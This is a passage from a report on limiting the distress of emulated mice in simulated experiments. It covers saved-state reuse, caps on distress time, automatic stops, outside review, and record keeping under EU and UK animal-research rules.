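They can run the calm six minutes once, save the state, and begin all five runs from there. Each run then needs only 120 simulated seconds. The whole experiment takes 360 + 5 × 120 = 960 simulated seconds, 600 of them in distress. Five complete tests would have taken 3,000, with 1,200 in distress. (If the calm part also has to vary, the researchers must repeat it, which costs computing time but causes no distress.)

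| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Speed | Run at speed 1. Don't slow the run unless someone has to watch live. |
| Cap on simulated time | Stop each run after 120 seconds of the distressing part, and the experiment after 600 seconds of distress in total. |
| Automatic stop | Check every 0.1 simulated seconds. Halt if distress exceeds the agreed level, if activity goes outside the range seen in living mice, or if the check itself fails. |
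| Review points | Pause before the distressing part and after every 30 simulated seconds of it. Only a reviewer from outside the team can resume the run. |
| Early end | After the first run, decide whether the other four are still necessary. |
| Restarts | Allow five starts from the saved state. Count every start in full, including any that crash. |
| After a stop | Copy the state to disk and clear it from the machine. Resume only when someone has removed the cause. |

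At each review point, the reviewer looks for distress that is worse than planned, because the test is meant to cause some distress. If the software misses the excess distress and the reviewer misses one case in five, it will last about 37 simulated seconds on average. With 21 reviews of five minutes each, the experiment takes about two hours. Running the same 960 simulated seconds at speed 0.01 would take 26 hours and 40 minutes.

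The cap on total distress matters more than the cap on each run. If the third run crashes after 100 seconds, the mouse has still gone through those 100 seconds, and the researchers have to deduct them from the time allowed for the remaining runs. Similarly, *Directive 2010/63/EU*, as quoted in *Endorsed Severity Assessment*, lets researchers reuse an animal only if they take account of its lifetime experience. The emulated mouse remembers none of its earlier runs, so the laboratory has to keep track of the total.

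The plan should also describe what the mouse is likely to experience. The Home Office's *Annex A HO response to the ASC's HBA review recommendations* accepts that licence applications should describe harms as the animal would experience them, and not just list steps such as "blood will be taken". For example, a plan for "five runs of 120 seconds from a saved state" should say that the mouse is likely to feel two minutes of fear in each run, so that reviewers can weigh that fear against the value of the data.

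For each run, the laboratory should record:

- the simulated and wall-clock time, and whether the machine was busy or idle between updates;
- the saved state, inputs and random numbers it started from;
- the reading at every check, and the worst level of distress in the run;
- every stop, its cause, and who allowed the run to resume.

UK researchers must keep their records of animal procedures for at least five years. An emulation's records should probably be kept longer, because researchers may later find a better sign of distress and could then search the old readings for pain that the first check missed. Saving the complete state at all 9,600 checks would take at least 670 terabytes by Schons's estimate, and recomputing the states would put the mouse through the test again. The researchers therefore have to decide before the first run which signals to keep, and they should include some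 they don't yet know how to interpret.
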